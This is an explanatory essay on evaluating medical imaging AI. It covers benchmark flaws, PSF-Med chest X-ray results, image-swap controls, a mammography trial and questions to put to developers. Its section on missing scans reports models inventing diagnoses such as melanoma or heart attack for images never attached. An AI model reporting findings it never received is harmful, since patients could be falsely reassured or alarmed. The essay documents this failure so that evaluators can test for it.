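Developers often respond to critical studies by saying that they have since replaced the models tested. The objection is fair when a study measures how well a model reads images. GPT-4V's failures in 2023 don't show how well a model released this autumn reads them, and even the late-2025 models that Asadi and colleagues tested have successors.

The objection that a study tested older models is much weaker when the study has found a fault in the benchmark. If the answer options give away the correct choice, they still do so when a newer model takes the test. The newer model may even find more of the clues, and its broader medical knowledge lets it infer more from the patient's history. So if newer models score higher when given the images and text together, that is no evidence that the gain from adding the images has also risen.

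PSF-Med's August 2026 results include several newer models. The oldest model in this table is GPT-5-mini, from August 2025. The results cover the 500 hardest yes-or-no questions from each of three chest X-ray collections, so they don't represent ordinary cases.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.6% | 87.6% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.8% | 72.0% | 32.8% |
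| Kimi K3 | 66.9% | 75.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.2% | 80.4% | 4.2% |
| Best constant answer | 59% | 60% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score in each column, but on MIMIC-CXR it leads GPT-5-mini by only about 12 questions. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 scored lower than GPT-5-mini on both MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. The VinDr column measures sensitivity, because the correct answer to all 500 questions is Yes. GPT-5-mini scored 4.2% on VinDr because it nearly always answered No. Claude Opus 5's VinDr score fell from 32.8% to 15.0% when its reasoning mode was off, so changing a setting can affect the score as much as changing the model.

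These accuracies don't measure how far the models relied on the images. PSF-Med also reports how GPT-5-mini's answers on MIMIC-CXR changed when the X-ray was swapped or removed. The model repeated 92.5% of its answers when given the same X-ray a second time. It repeated 58.4% with another patient's X-ray and 59.0% with no X-ray, when about 51% would match by chance. Swapping in another patient's X-ray lowered its accuracy from 68.3% to 57.0%, far more than chance would. GPT-5-mini therefore did use the X-rays on these questions, even though its accuracy was only about ten points above that of always answering Yes. The project also ran image controls on the newer models, but only GPT-5-mini has the repeat run that shows how many answers change by chance.

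In the most recent study, Gurram and colleagues erased lesions from images, and models as new as GPT-6 Astra still reported many of the erased findings. The problem therefore persists in models newer than those in which researchers first described it, though its size has to be measured again for each new model. A developer who objects that the published results are out of date can rerun the tests. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that their tests with swapped and covered images require a few thousand extra answers per system.

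### Diagnoses for scans that never arrived

A model that reads images well could still be unsafe if it reports on images it hasn't received. Ordinary benchmarks don't test for this because they always include the images.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an ECG, a pathology slide and a photograph of the skin, but attached no images. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. The most common results included "normal" and no diagnosis, a category that includes replies mentioning the missing image. Diseases together outnumbered both. The most common diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

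This same model scored about 40 points higher on MedXpertQA-MM with the images than without them, so a model can evidently gain many points from images and still invent findings when there is no image.

In practice, a failed upload could produce the same situation as silent removal. Suppose a patient with chest pain photographs an ECG and sends it through a clinic's app, which inserts the patient's message into a standard prompt that begins "Here is the patient's ECG." The photograph is too large, or the connection drops, and the app sends the text without it. The model replies that the tracing shows a heart attack. The app displays no error because it has received a normal reply.

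The reply would look like any other and fit the symptoms. A doctor who compared it with the tracing would probably notice the mistake, but one who used the app to decide which tracings to open first might not. The patient would have little chance of noticing. An invented normal finding could be even more dangerous, because a patient whose photograph of a melanoma failed to upload might be reassured and never see a doctor.

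How often this happens is unknown. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask chatbots about their health each week. Asadi and colleagues give a similar number, but as a daily figure. Most of those questions probably involve no scan, and consumer chat interfaces are better at detecting a missing image. The greater risk may be in products that other companies build on these models, especially if the standard prompt states that an image is attached.

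Newer models may also behave better. The nine commercial models that Gurram and colleagues tested all flagged a grey picture as a problem, but that doesn't show what they would do with no picture. The safest solution, which doesn't depend on the model, is for the app to check that the image arrived before it sends the request, and to display the image beside the reply so the user can see what the model received.

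### Evidence from patients

No benchmark score can establish that a model is fit for patients, and some developers acknowledge this. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues present Harrison.ai's radiology model and state that it "has not been cleared for clinical use". To justify clinical use, a developer needs evidence of what happens to patients when doctors use the system.

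Some imaging AI has that kind of evidence. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening in *The Lancet*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

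The benchmark ablations are not relevant to this result. The developers built the system for one task, so there were no answer options or patient histories that could reveal the answer. The researchers judged it by the cancers that doctors found in the participating women, at screening or afterwards, rather than by its agreement with a report. Even if the system relied on some unexpected feature of the mammograms, the radiologists who used it still found a larger share of the cancers.

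If the system relied on an unexpected feature, such as something peculiar to the trial's machines, it might still do worse in a hospital with different ones. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so its results don't show how well the AI works alone. They also aren't evidence for other products, particularly general-purpose models. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* reports that GPT-5 trails purpose-built mammography systems, which exceed 80% accuracy.

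### Questions to put to a developer

1. What did the model score without the images, how did you count refusals, and what would the best constant answer have scored?
2. When you replaced an image with one that has a different correct answer, how often did the model give the new answer?
3. Who were the people in your comparison, what did they see, and how well did they do without the images?
4. How many cases were normal, and how often did the model report a finding in them?
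5. Where did the correct answers come from, and did anyone check them against the images?
6. Did you test the version and settings that you are selling?
7. What does the product do when an image fails to upload? Can you demonstrate it?
8. Has anyone tested the product with patients like ours, and what happened to them?
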